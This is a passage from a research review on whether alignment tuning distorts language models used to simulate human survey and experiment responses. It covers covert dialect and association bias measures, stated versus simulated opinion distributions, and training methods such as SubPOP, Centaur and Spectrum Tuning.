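In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had the most capable models available simulate participants in social science experiments. The models greatly exaggerated the effects of the experimental treatments. Their average error in Cohen's d ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, larger than most effects in psychology. This can happen even when the averages are right, if the simulated people are too alike. If a treatment raises people's answers by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1,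 d is 0.3. If the simulated answers rise by the same amount but have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 3. The study did not compare these models with their base versions, so it does not show how much of the problem comes from tuning.

Frontier models do much better when researchers ask for a forecast instead of simulated participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economic studies and asked them to estimate the results, using papers released after the models' training data ended. For 862 effects from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. More capable models tended to be more accurate, though the differences were not always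 significant. Forecasting average effects does not require a model to reproduce how much individuals differ, but these results show that a tuned model can contain accurate information about how people behave even if it simulates participants poorly.

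## Is the lost information erased or only hidden?

An aligned model that simulates people poorly may still contain accurate information about them. If it does, a better question or a little extra training might recover it. If tuning has overwritten the information, researchers need the base model or new human data. Gonen and Goldberg showed that a standard measure of bias in debiased word embeddings can read zero while most of the bias remains. Aligned language models contain similar remnants, but these are useful to social scientists only if they still match what people think.

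### Judging speakers by their dialect

In a matched guise test, listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers, so any difference in their judgements reflects attitudes to the dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this test to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standardized American English, so that "I be so happy", for example, became "I am so happy". The model read a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers looked up the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". For each adjective, the association score is:

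average over all pairs of log(probability after the dialect tweet ÷ probability after its translation)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after a tweet and 0.002 after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the adjective with the dialect, even though the prompts never mention race.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, that are now outdated. They compared the models' adjectives with those that Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 to 2012. When prompts named the group, the models' adjectives were mostly favourable and most resembled those from 2012. When prompts indicated the group only through dialect, the adjectives most resembled those from 1933, including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", and were on average more negative than those in any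 of the human studies.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with its aligned successor, GPT-3.5, to see what tuning had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for the named group rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison used only nine prompts, and the two models differed in more than preference training.

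In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by tuning the base model Llama 3 8B themselves, using DPO and two other preference methods. The overall pattern of dialect associations hardly changed, while associations with named racial groups changed more. Their training was much lighter than a commercial developer's, so heavier tuning might change these associations more.

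Their results also raise doubts about what the scores measure. Llama 3 8B associated both the most unfavourable and the most favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with the standard variety. Mistral 7B, another open model, showed a clearly different pattern even before tuning. If the scores measured American attitudes accurately, two base models should have produced similar scores.

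Hofmann and colleagues argue that the contrast between open and covert stereotypes mirrors American society, where many white people report positive attitudes to African Americans but act on negative ones. That may be right, but participants in the human studies they used answered questions about a named group, not about the writers of these tweets. The resemblance to 1933 could come from attitudes that people now conceal, or from online parodies of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues mention these parodies as a source of prejudice in training text, and they may be the work of relatively few people.

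Newer models still show such biases. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found them in judgements about housing, for both African American English and Nigerian varieties of English.

### Passing one bias test and failing another

GPT-4 did well on older tests of bias. When a question did not contain enough information to decide which of two people had done something wrong, it correctly declined to choose 98 percent of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, nevertheless found stereotypes in it by adapting the Implicit Association Test. Their prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is:

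bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + the same share for the second label − 1

GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven science subjects and "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no pattern and 1 means a perfect stereotype. GPT-4 also labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which scores 1.

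The researchers tested eight aligned models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found the expected association for 19. The models also made stereotyped decisions, such as suggesting that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. When GPT-4 sorted words and made a decision in the same prompt, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. Some of that link may exist only because GPT-4 kept its decision consistent with how it had just sorted the words.

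A perfect score does not mean the public holds a stereotype strongly. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with human scores, which depend on reaction times. Tuning can also inflate the scores. If it has narrowed a model's answers, the model may give the same label every time, even when the corpus leans only slightly toward it.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on racial stereotypes. In the explicit test, the models rated how much they agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Tuning reduced the share of biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. In the word association test, where 50 percent would mean no bias, tuning raised the share from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen an association while hiding it from direct questions.

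But most of this increase disappears when the wording changes. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure was 38.5 percent, which leans in the opposite direction. When they told the model that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6 percent, almost the same as with no explanation. The aligned model was apparently treating "black" and "white" as colours, and English has long used darkness as a metaphor for evil.

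Measurements inside the smaller Llama 3 8B support this explanation. The researchers copied the model's internal activations for "black" and "white" into a separate prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's activations pushed the answer toward colour, while the base model's favoured neither much. Inserting activations from a prompt that was clearly about race cut biased associations from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, so the colour reading explains only part of the score. The base model's result on the explicit test is also hard to interpret. Random answers would produce about 50 percent as well, so the base model may have had no clear opinion for tuning to remove.

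Settings that have nothing to do with public opinion can change the scores as well. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
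| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, but for Claude the researchers only turned on reasoning, and the score fell by more than two-thirds. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone that "cause" picks up from phrases like "cause damage". It therefore seems to suppress stereotypes in particular, and turning it off makes them visible again. The way a task is presented also affects how much bias appears. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets one at a time and in pairs, and found more bias in the pairs. Bai and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person instead of choosing between two.

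Not all associations survive tuning. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did.

The best way to check whether a model's associations match the public's is to give people and models the same kind of test. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is a street variety of Dutch that borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and languages of Morocco. The researchers analysed results from 83 Dutch speakers, who took an Implicit Association Test and a rating task. The models took Bai and colleagues' word association test and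 the same rating task. People and models both associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models.

This is encouraging, but it is an easy case. Straattaal did develop in communities with many migrants, and a model could have learned that fact from an encyclopedia without absorbing anyone's attitude. Agreement about who speaks a dialect is also weaker evidence than agreement about whether its speakers are lazy or honest. Aligned models clearly retain many associations from their training text, but researchers have rarely shown that those associations match the public's attitudes in strength.

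### Knowing how a group would answer

Survey researchers can look for hidden information more directly by asking the model for it. In 2025, Nicole Meister, Carlos Guestrin and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared several ways to obtain a group's response distribution from a language model. Models did best when they wrote out the percentages, and they described a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues have since found the same difference in aligned models.

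In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 political questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and also stated the group's distribution of answers directly.

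The stated distribution was closer than the simulated answers to the human distribution in 77.3 percent of cases. The two methods differed most in the spread of answers. On average, the standard deviation was 0.04 too high for the stated distributions and 0.42 too low for the simulated answers, often because all 20 simulated answers were identical. Simulation sometimes did better when nearly everyone in a group agreed.

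The test was somewhat unfair to simulation because every simulated member of a group had the same three characteristics, whereas a normal silicon sample varies many more. But adding more may not help much, since GPT-4o had the same problem when it played people described by six characteristics.

The errors in the stated distributions were also easier to predict than the simulation's. Using only the question and the group, Gong and colleagues predicted about half of the variation in the stated distributions' overall error on held-out questions. For the simulation, their predictions were worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could therefore get some warning about which stated percentages to distrust.

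The model may have memorized some results, since the survey data came out seven months before its training text ended. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check on this. It compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open aligned models, including some that reason before answering, and collected 32 million simulated responses. The surveys covered votes in the American election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025, as well as American views on social change. Even for the stated distributions, the model read one person's characteristics and wrote a probability for each answer. The researchers then averaged these probabilities within groups.

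Stated distributions matched groups better than single choices did for all three elections, but slightly worse for the questions on social change. Compared with single choices, they reduced the total variation distance by 0.05 for the American election, 0.11 for the 2017 German election and 0.01 for the 2025 German election. Token probabilities did far worse on the German elections, increasing the distance by 0.36 and 0.61. These figures are regression estimates for the baseline model and answer format.

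The gain was smaller in 2025 because single choices did better that year. In the same regression, the error of the stated distributions was about 0.22 in both 2017 and 2025. The 2025 result almost certainly came too late to be in the models' training text, so memorization does not seem to explain how well they stated the distributions. Written reasoning did not consistently help.

Tuned models also retain information about how people respond to experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and coauthors had GPT-4 predict how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects of 476 treatments. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training text, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

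A correlation of 0.85 accounts for 72 percent of the variation in the effects, but it does not penalize exaggeration. Ye, Huo and colleagues later found exaggeration when newer models simulated participants. In Vivalt's test of economic forecasts, which does penalize exaggeration, GPT-6 Astra still beat a forecast based on the average effect.

### Prompts against socially desirable answers

If tuning makes a model give polite answers when it plays a person, a different prompt might avoid the problem. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and two aligned Llama 3.1 models on ten questions from the American National Election Studies. Each model simulated 5,441 respondents. With the original wording, GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly the same answer for every respondent on racial diversity and on drug addiction,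 while real people's answers varied much more.

One alternative replaced loaded words such as "good" and "bad" with neutral ones, asked about policies instead of groups where possible, and put the question in the third person, as in "How would this respondent assess". Another told the model to value logic and objectivity. A third used a preamble common in surveys on sensitive topics, which asks for sincerity and promises that nobody will judge the answers. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common:

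| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| Neutral, third-person wording | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Instruction to be logical | 0.143 | 0.135 |
| Request for sincerity | 0.148 | 0.127 |

The neutral wording reduced the error by about a quarter, while the other two prompts increased it. Asking for sincerity may fail because the model has no private opinion to reveal. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the request may instead signal an evaluation and so encourage safe answers, but they did not test this. They also reversed the meaning of six questions, but the results were unstable, partly because the reversed questions were often about something slightly different.

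The third-person wording may work because it has the model predict a person's answer instead of playing that person. Li, Wang and colleagues similarly found that models leaned less toward flattering answers when predicting than when role-playing. But Chapala and colleagues changed several features of the wording at once, so their experiment cannot show which one helped.

The improvement also varied between questions and models. For GPT-4.1 mini, the new wording lowered the divergence on racial diversity from 0.254 to 0.186, which was still large, but raised it on income inequality from 0.044 to 0.104. The new wording helped the smaller Llama model on nine of the ten questions, but the larger one improved significantly on only two. The larger model had already given too many answers at both extremes, and the new wording pushed some of them further from the human answers, which were more moderate.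 Without human answers, a researcher would not know on which questions a model had improved.

### When tuning removes an ability

Better wording cannot help if a model no longer contains the information needed to predict a group's answers. This happened to the models that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer deliberately trained toward one side of a cultural value. Commercial tuning, however, usually combines many aims.

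The researchers gave a model a question with two possible answers, each expressing one side of a value, then described one side and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted the question as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides. By the end of training, steerability was near zero because the models chose the trained side regardless of the instructions. In a separate recognition test, the model only had to identify which answer expressed the side described. Recognition declined along with steerability, and steering rarely succeeded where recognition failed. A smaller experiment repeated the supervised fine-tuning part of the study with Pew survey questions, using the opposing majority views of two demographic groups as the two sides.

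At certain stages of training, a model that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still generate arguments for it in free text. With further training, this ability declined too.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final versions of Llama 3.1 only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent on questions not used in the training. When the prompt did not specify a side, the models still mostly chose the one they had originally been trained to prefer.

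Such a fast recovery suggests that one-sided training had not erased what the models knew about the opposing values. A few examples could hardly have taught the models from scratch what collectivism implies for unfamiliar decisions. The examples more likely restored the connection between that knowledge and the answer options. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task. Dierking and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

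For a survey researcher, restored steerability is only a partial recovery. A model that can pick the collectivist answer on request may still give the wrong share of people who would choose it. The original share may be impossible to recover from the tuned probabilities. Suppose an aligned model gives answer A a probability of 92 percent. The base model may have given it 60 percent, with tuning favouring A by a reward difference of 0.5 at β = 4. Or the base model may have given it 92 percent, with tuning favouring neither answer. Without knowing the rewards, a researcher cannot tell which split the base model had. Developers could try to preserve a chosen split during training, as Dierking and colleagues propose with stance-distribution matching, but that would not restore a split the model has already lost.

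### The reading that survives best

Stated distributions survive tuning best. In the matched comparisons by *SimBench* and by Grief-Albert and colleagues, most of the larger aligned models' stated percentages were more accurate than their base versions' answers. Associations often survive too, but what they measure is less clear because using a synonym or changing the reasoning setting can change the scores. Tuning damages silicon samples most, and the tested wording changes repair only part of the damage.

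However, a stated distribution usually covers one question at a time, so it does not show whether the people who hold one opinion also hold another. A researcher could ask the model for the overlap, but none of these comparisons tested how accurately it would answer.

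## Can a model be trained or chosen for measurement instead?

Alignment tuning makes a model less representative of the public because it trains the model to give answers that raters or developers prefer. Researchers can use similar methods to train a model to match human data instead, such as survey percentages or the choices people made in an experiment. They can also choose a model without commercial tuning. Both options work to some extent, but a model that matches one kind of human data may still be wrong about another.

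### Training on survey percentages

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from American opinion surveys. It contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs. Each pair matches a group, such as people who live in the South, with the distribution of that group's responses to one question. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew Research Center polls. The 133 questions kept for testing come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs.

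For each pair, the prompt contains a description of the group and the question, and the model assigns token probabilities to the lettered options. Training lowers the forward KL divergence between the survey percentages and those probabilities. If 60 percent of a group chose A and 40 percent chose B, a model that gives A 92 percent and B 8 percent has a divergence of 0.39, which reaches zero only when the model matches the 60–40 split. This training therefore spreads out an overconfident model's probabilities, whereas fine-tuning on one approved answer per prompt concentrates them.

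Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions with different targets to test how much the target matters. Before this training, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers in OpinionQA was 0.173. Training it to predict each group's most common answer lowered the distance only to 0.163, while training it to predict the percentage of each group that chose each answer lowered it to 0.106.

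The table shows the results of training four base models on the full percentages:

| Model | OpinionQA: before | OpinionQA: after | GSS: before | GSS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Predicting an even split across the options would score 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. The floor is about 0.03 on both, the distance that chance alone produces when a sample is redrawn from the same respondents. On OpinionQA, training therefore removed about 41 percent of Llama 3 70B's avoidable error.

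The gains extended to groups missing from the training data. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet training removed 38 to 55 percent of Llama 2 7B's avoidable error for the four age groups in OpinionQA. It removed less for Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and for people whose race the survey recorded as "other" (28 percent).

The study also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. Before the survey training, the chat version's error on OpinionQA was 0.308, far worse than splitting probability evenly among the answers, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. The base version's error was 0.173, barely better than an even split, so alignment tuning had added overconfidence more than it had removed knowledge of the public. After the survey training, the two versions had similar errors on OpinionQA, 0.109 and 0.106, but the chat version was still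 clearly worse on the GSS, at 0.148 compared with 0.121. Survey training can therefore repair most of the damage from alignment tuning, although much of the final accuracy probably comes from the new data rather than from recovered knowledge.

These tests do not show that such a model can follow changes in opinion, because most of the OpinionQA polls are older than the training polls, and the GSS questions date from the same period as the training data. Suh and colleagues list change over time as an open question. More data would help only slowly, since they estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much, or about 80,000 questions, to reach an error of 0.07.

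Training on individual answers had mixed results in *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three open models on about 44,000 interview dialogues, 411,000 survey records and a smaller set of data annotated by experts. The resulting SurveyLM models correctly predicted whether a person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative in 55 to 57 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 45 percent for the original models with a few examples in the prompt. But when the researchers added up the predictions within groups, the Wasserstein distance from the real distributions hardly changed. It fell from 0.302 to 0.297 for one model and rose slightly for the other two. The group test had only 36 cases, but it suggests that a model can get better at predicting individual answers without getting better at reproducing a group's spread of opinion.

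### Training on people's choices

*Centaur* (2024) applied a similar idea to psychology experiments. The researchers trained the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They used the usual next-token prediction loss but computed it only on the tokens that recorded people's responses, so the model learned how common each response is, including mistakes.

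Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that were not in its training data. It predicted people's responses better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28, though a standard error of 0.10 leaves the size of the gain uncertain. The training did not seem to weaken the model's other abilities, since *Centaur* found that the model performed about as well as before on a set of standard benchmarks.

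Smaller versions transfer less well. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. All fourteen predicted new participants better than the best untuned model, Qwen3 14B, on the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training data. A researcher with a new kind of experiment may therefore do better with a larger base model than with a small one trained on other experiments.

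Rewording a scenario can also make models' answers diverge from people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the wording of moral scenarios and found that models' answers did not consistently change as people's did. Answers from Centaur and Llama 3.1 70B correlated better with people's than those from two older OpenAI chat models, but the study rejects the claim that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

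Most of *SimBench* consists of questions unlike those in Psych-101, so it tests whether Centaur's training helps with surveys too. The table gives scores out of 100 for the two sizes of Llama 3.1:

| Model | Base | Trained on human choices | Ordinary alignment tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 8.54 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | 14.50 | −0.15 |

At the larger size, ordinary tuning helped about twice as much as training on human choices. *SimBench* attributes this to better instruction following, and Centaur's smaller gain to keeping the base model's ability to represent divided opinion. But only the ordinary aligned models stated their distributions directly, which suits them much better than token probabilities, so their lead of 16.56 to 8.54 may come partly from the method used. At the smaller size, training on human choices helped more, so neither kind of training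 has a dependable advantage on surveys.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) lists newer models of this type, including Socrates, whose developers trained it on data from social science surveys.

### Keeping several views during tuning

SubPOP and Centaur produce specialized models. Two other methods are meant to train a model to follow a description or please its users while keeping its answers varied.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected data from more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid, such as opinions, ratings and random draws. Each training text starts with a description of the source, followed by several examples from it in random order. For survey data, the examples can be one person's answers to a series of questions. The model is trained to predict only the answers. It has little more than the description to help it predict the first answer, so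 it does best by spreading its probability over the answers that fit. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones.

The researchers trained three base models this way and compared them with the original base models and the developers' aligned versions on seven datasets kept out of training. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better. Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning improved the match in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one. The aligned versions were worse than the base models in 20 of the 21. These are the results for GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys:

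| Model | Base | Spectrum Tuning | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.077 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.163 |

The Spectrum-tuned models improve modestly on the base models, but they are much easier to use. They put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, while the base models put only about half there. They were generally worse than ordinary aligned models on standard tests of ability, so they would not replace a commercial assistant.

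The study also provides some of the clearest evidence that the effect of tuning depends on its target. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same procedure on tasks that mostly have one right answer, the average divergence rose from 0.083 in the base models to 0.111. With an equal amount of data from their own collection, it was 0.086, and with the full collection, it fell to 0.069.

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, keeps ordinary preference training but adds a second penalty. The developer chooses a target, such as 60 percent of answers on one side of an issue and 40 percent on the other. Training then maximizes:

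average reward − (1/β) × KL from the base model − (1/η) × KL from the target shares

A smaller η enforces the target more strictly. Dierking and colleagues prove that at the optimum, while the target is having an effect, each side's share is proportional to:

(share after ordinary tuning)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β ÷ (β + η)

In the earlier example of a base model that splits 60–40 between A and B, ordinary tuning at β = 4 raised A's share to 92 percent. With a 60–40 target and η = 1, A's share is only 69 percent, and it would not exceed 71 percent however large β became. Within each side, the model still favours the higher-reward answers just as it would under ordinary tuning.

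In practice, one language model picks out the prompts that raise the issue and another rates the stance of each response. The method compares the target with the pooled ratings from all these prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60–40 target by always taking one side on six questions out of ten and the other side on the remaining four. This would suit an assistant that should not always favour one side, but it would be useless for estimating how people answer any particular question. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the model's stances on one cultural value closer to the target while other training rewarded one side of a different value.

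A model also cannot serve as a measuring instrument if its developer's choice of target determines its result. If the target comes from a survey, the model can add to the survey's findings only on questions the survey did not include.

### Do the answers fit together?

All these tests compare answers one question at a time, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about which opinions go together. In the earlier example, 30 percent of a population agree with each of two sexist statements, and 24 percent agree with both. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups, and each statement has the agreement of 50 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. A model trained like those of Suh and colleagues might reproduce these group percentages exactly. But if a researcher used those percentages to draw each simulated person's two answers independently, only 13 percent of the simulated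 people would agree with both.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that better matches people's answers to single questions also better matches the relations between their answers. They compared two ways of making the small aligned model Phi-3 Mini represent ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The first was to describe the group in the prompt. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a version of the model with a separate add-on for each group, trained on posts from a Reddit forum where members of that group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. The researchers asked each version 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

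OpinionGPT matched the response distributions better for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues also calculated each group's average answer to each of 175 questions, leaving out those whose answers have no natural order, and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. They then correlated the human results with the simulated ones to check whether the same pairs of questions were closely related in both. This second correlation was 0.090 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for the described groups, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human respondents.

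Neither method came close to the human pattern. It is less clear which one did better. OpinionGPT's correlations were slightly closer in size to the human ones, with a typical error of 0.64 compared with 0.68, but the described groups did better on both measures when the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics.

Because the correlations were calculated from ten group averages, they show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but not whether the same individuals hold both views. The study also covered only one small model, and OpinionGPT's training text came from Reddit rather than surveys. The study therefore doesn't show that SubPOP's models have the same fault, only that better results on single questions don't rule it out.

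One possible remedy is to give the model each simulated person's earlier answers before asking the next question. Spectrum Tuning trains models on sequences of this kind. Sorensen and colleagues tested it on the World Values Survey by having models predict a person's next answer from up to 21 others. The Spectrum-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 26 percent, compared with 22 percent for the base model and under 2 percent for the aligned one. But all three models' top guesses were right 40 to 43 percent of the time. The training therefore made the probabilities more realistic but did little to improve the model's ability to predict one opinion from another.

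### Which base models remain available?

Researchers who want to avoid alignment tuning, or replace it with their own training, need a base model. Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to the base versions of closed models, and ask whether these companies could offer models with realistic distributions without giving up safety constraints.

Several developers do publish base models. The table lists those used in *SimBench*, by Oh and Gobet and by Grief-Albert and colleagues, so it is not a complete catalogue:

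| Developer | Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 to 70 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | 1 to 27 |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 0.135 to 3 |

A downloaded model stays available whatever its developer does next, but its knowledge of society goes out of date, and newer releases do not always include a large replacement. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base model as large as Qwen2.5 72B, which predicted behaviour best in their tests. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a large, older base model and a smaller, more recent one.

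Newer base models may also be partly tuned already, since Olmo 3's base training includes instruction data and some commercial corpora include text written by other models. Comparing such a base model with its aligned version would miss any change the instruction data had already caused. The extra data may improve a base model's answers to questions with lettered options, but it also makes the model's probabilities harder to interpret as a record of what people write online.

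Few developers publish enough detail to show how common this is or how much it affects answers about attitudes. Researchers could measure this effect in Olmo 3 by giving the same survey questions to versions from before and after instruction data was added to its training.

### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep AI-written text out of a model is to train it from scratch on documents from before such text existed. In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and coauthors proposed using models trained on historical text to study the minds of people who are no longer alive to be surveyed. Several models trained this way now exist.

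In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, which can all reveal later facts. Such leaks are hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a larger model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, could name the person who was American president in 1936.

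Tuning can also introduce modern language and assumptions into a model trained on old text, because modern instruction data contains them. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues allowed only responses made of words from a passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 instructions for these responses, and people checked the instructions for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned to write instructions and produced almost 288,000 more examples.

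To check the cutoff, the researchers measured the probability that TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoff works, although newer words in the descriptions of later events could account for some of the difference.

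TypewriterLM's main weakness is its general ability. Its base version answered 43 percent of questions correctly on a test of easy science, compared with 77 percent for the base version of Qwen3 4B, a smaller modern model. Some of those questions may assume knowledge that nobody had in 1913, but a weak model may misunderstand a survey question or a description of a respondent.

TypewriterLM could help a historian study what authors of the period took for granted. But almost 98 percent of its training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, mostly from the nineteenth century. Its answers therefore mix the views of several generations of published authors and are weak evidence of what people who never wrote a book thought. Opinion polls did not exist in 1913, so a historian cannot use surveys from the time to check how far the authors' views differed from everyone else's.

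Ranke-4B may be easier to check. It is a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could compare the later versions with early human data, such as the 1933 study of stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues used. They could also compare versions with different cutoffs to measure change over time, as Garg and colleagues did with word embeddings from each decade. But if each later version is also trained on all the earlier text, the change will look smaller than it was.

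Historical models can be cheap to train. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. It reproduced the style of the period much better than a present-day model did, but its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the approach to Classical Chinese, with a model trained on pre-modern works. Its developers used a modern language model to sort the books by date.

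### Models of one community or news diet

Researchers can also train a model further on text from one part of present-day society, as OpinionGPT does with Reddit forums. Its add-ons reflect people who choose to answer strangers' questions, mostly in English, on a site whose users tend to be young. Williams and colleagues found that OpinionGPT represented older people and people from the Middle East less well than other groups. It often exaggerated disagreement within a group, whereas describing the group in a prompt greatly reduced that disagreement.

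Combining several community models does not necessarily give realistic percentages. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method in which models trained on text from different communities each comment on a question, and an aligned model uses their comments to produce the final answer. The method cut errors in predicting a group's most common answer from 73 to 56 percent of cases. But its average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for an even split across the answers. Suh and colleagues suggest the aligned model increased the distance by concentrating its probability on a few answers.

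In 2023, Eric Chu and coauthors trained language models on the news that different audiences read, watched or heard, and used them to predict answers to American surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the news closely. Researchers can update such a model as news comes out, which makes it useful for studying how coverage might shape opinion. But it learns from what the news reported, so researchers still need data from people to find out who followed that news and whether they believed it.

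## Can human data correct a distorted model?

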